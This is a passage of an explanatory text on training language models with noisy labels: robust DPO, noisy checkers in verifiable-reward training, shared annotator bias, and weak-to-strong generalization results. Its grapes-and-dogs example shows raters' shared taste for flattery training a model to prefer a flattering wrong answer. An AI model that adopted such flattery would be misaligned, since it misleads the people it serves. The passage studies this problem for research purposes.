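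Chowdhury and colleagues prove that robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many comparisons as DPO with clean labels. They assume that the model scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features and that the data cover every feature direction. Covering every direction requires more comparisons than features, so the guarantee doesn't extend to models that interpolate.

Their main experiment trained GPT-2 Large to complete film reviews with a positive sentiment, using 10,000 comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped. The table shows the average reward after training, as scored by a sentiment classifier. For the last column, they trained a reward model with the same losses and then used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

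| Training | DPO | Reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Noisy labels, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Noisy labels, smoothed loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Noisy labels, robust loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Ordinary DPO performed worst at step 400, with a reward of 0.72. At 16 comparisons per step, training had covered less than two-thirds of one pass through the data, so it probably hadn't reused any labels. Noise can evidently disrupt DPO without the repeated exposure that memorization usually requires.

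This task favors the robust loss, which encourages large reward gaps, because more positive reviews always score higher. The average reward also doesn't show how far the model moved from its starting point. The researchers had removed pairs with similar rewards and used the true flip rate in the robust loss.

They also trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues without adding noise. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for smoothed DPO. But they chose ρ = 0.1 because it worked best for robust DPO, then used the same value for smoothing. The results support trying the robust loss but don't show that it beats well-tuned smoothing on real preferences.

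If the disagreement is genuine, correcting for it is a mistake. In the earlier example, 84% of people preferred detailed answers and 16% preferred short ones. A developer who treated the 16% as errors and set ρ = 0.16 would get a corrected preference of (0.84 − 0.16)/0.68, or 100%. The robust loss would then train the model as if everyone preferred detailed answers.

### Noisy automatic rewards

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace annotators with a program that checks each answer. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, often uses an algorithm called GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The program can reject correct answers, for instance because of their format, or accept wrong ones.

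*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes this noise with a single number:

J = P(accept | correct) − P(accept | wrong)

If a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, the difference, J, is 0.6. A correct answer then gets 0.6 more reward on average than a wrong one. In the paper's simplified model of GRPO, wrong answers die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative, so noise mainly affects the speed of learning as long as J stays above zero. Experiments on programming tasks with synthetic noise showed the same change at J = 0.

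J is also the determinant of the checker's transition matrix, so the earlier loss corrections have counterparts here. For this checker, subtracting 0.3 from each reward and dividing by 0.6 gives correct answers an average reward of 1 and wrong answers an average of 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a backward and a forward correction. Both improved reasoning under synthetic and real checker noise, and the forward one was more stable under heavy noise.

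*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the view that this kind of training tolerates noise. It attributes one earlier result to a "noisy" dataset that still contained correct answers, much as random labels are sometimes right. It also argues that studies of random noise don't describe real checkers, which usually follow fixed rules and make the same mistake every time.

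That objection may explain much of the conflict. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 200 of 1,000 mathematics problems. The checker then accepts 80% of correct answers overall, the same rate as a checker that rejects 20% of correct answers at random. But with random rejection, J is positive on every problem, whereas with the faulty key, the checker rejects every correct answer to those 200 problems and accepts one particular wrong answer to each.

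The harm then depends on whether the model ever gives that wrong answer. If it doesn't, all its attempts score zero, and it learns nothing from the problem under GRPO. If the wrong answer is a common mistake, GRPO reinforces it every time the model makes it. As with Massart noise, the condition has to hold case by case. J must be positive on each problem, so a positive average is poor reassurance about a real answer key.

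Many remedies from image classification are poorly suited to this setting. According to *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026), transition matrices assume a fixed list of classes, but the possible wrong answers to a mathematics problem can't be listed in advance. Selecting examples with small losses is also unreliable, because those examples aren't necessarily useful in reinforcement learning.

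### Errors that annotators share

Human annotators who share a bias can resemble the faulty answer key. Suppose one answer correctly warns that grapes are poisonous to dogs, while the other praises the owner's care and says a few grapes are fine. Accuracy gives the correct answer a reward advantage of 1, so annotators who judge only accuracy pick it 73% of the time.

If 20% of raters' choices are flipped at random, the correct answer still wins 64% of comparisons. If there are no flips, but the raters share a taste for flattery that adds 1.5 to the reward of the other answer, the correct answer wins only 38%.

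| | Random flips | Shared taste for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer wins one comparison | 64% | 38% |
| Correct answer wins the majority of 101 comparisons | 99.8% | 0.6% |
| Preference for the correct answer after robust correction at ρ = 0.2 | 73% | 30% |

More data makes the right ranking almost certain in the first column and the wrong one almost certain in the second. The robust correction restores the original 73% in the first column but raises the learned preference for flattery in the second from 62% to 70%. Smoothing would weaken that preference without reversing it.

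Annotators who share a bias agree with one another, so a high agreement rate isn't evidence that they are right. Detecting the bias requires information beyond the labels, such as a veterinarian's judgment.

### Do strong models copy a weaker supervisor's errors?

A strong model may already know that grapes are poisonous, in which case it could learn what the annotators were trying to reward without adopting their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this possibility by using small language models in place of human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct labels, used its predictions to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They then measured

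gap recovered = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

where the ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. Students recovered much less, usually about 10% and almost never more than 20%, when they learned to predict the human preferences used to train ChatGPT's reward models. This task is the closest to RLHF, so the benchmark results are too optimistic a guide to RLHF.

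The students did copy their supervisors' errors. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. On two-class tasks where the supervisor is right more than half the time, this can't happen if the two make mistakes independently, because even a perfect student would agree with the supervisor only when the supervisor was right. On the preference task, students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse well before finishing one pass through the training data. They can't have been memorizing repeated examples, so they were probably learning patterns in their supervisors' mistakes.

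Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. A smaller experiment suggests that the kind of error matters more than capacity. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on one language model's features for science questions. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce its mistakes and hardly improved on it. The student was much more accurate than its training labels when the researchers replaced the supervisor's labels with randomly flipped ones of the same accuracy.

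Standard protections against label noise didn't help much in their main experiments. They found no improvement from generalized cross-entropy and no significant improvement from dropout or stronger weight decay. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student's confidence in its own predictions worked better on the benchmarks. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the labels were preferences, training the student first on the text of the answers, without the preference labels, raised the gap recovered by 10 to 20 points.

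Later theory gives reasons to expect both the gains and the copying. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) asks whether a student needs any advantage over its teacher, such as more capacity or stronger regularization. In one setting, both use minimum-norm linear regression, and the student trains on m new inputs labeled by the teacher. For independent features of equal variance and a true signal of strength 1, the student's expected error with m below d is

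(m/d) × teacher's error + (1 − m/d)

The student loses part of the teacher's error but also part of the signal. In the earlier regression table, a teacher just past the interpolation threshold had an error of 2.59, and a student with m = d/2 would have an error of 1.80. If the teacher's error were 0.75, the same student would do worse than the teacher, with an error of 0.88. Once m reaches d, the student copies the teacher exactly. So when the features have equal variance, a student improves on its teacher only if the teacher does worse than always predicting zero. The student could do better if the signal lay in a few strong directions, as in self-distillation.

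*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its framework, training on biased supervisors' labels doesn't converge to the correct answer. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits that depend on how accurate and well calibrated the supervisor is, and warns against training too long on weak labels.

Selecting examples may help with some shared biases. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors that rely on misleading cues, such as a background that often appears with one class. It reports consistent gains from retraining the student with generalized cross-entropy on the examples where the student is most confident. Burns and colleagues saw no benefit from that loss alone, so the selection may matter more than the loss. Selection can work only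 if the student's confident predictions are less biased than the labels it was trained on.

Human supervisors may be easier to imitate than the small models in these experiments. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing, including human mistakes and flattery, but Burns and colleagues' student models had no comparable training in predicting small models' errors. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their results may be too optimistic about models that learn from people.
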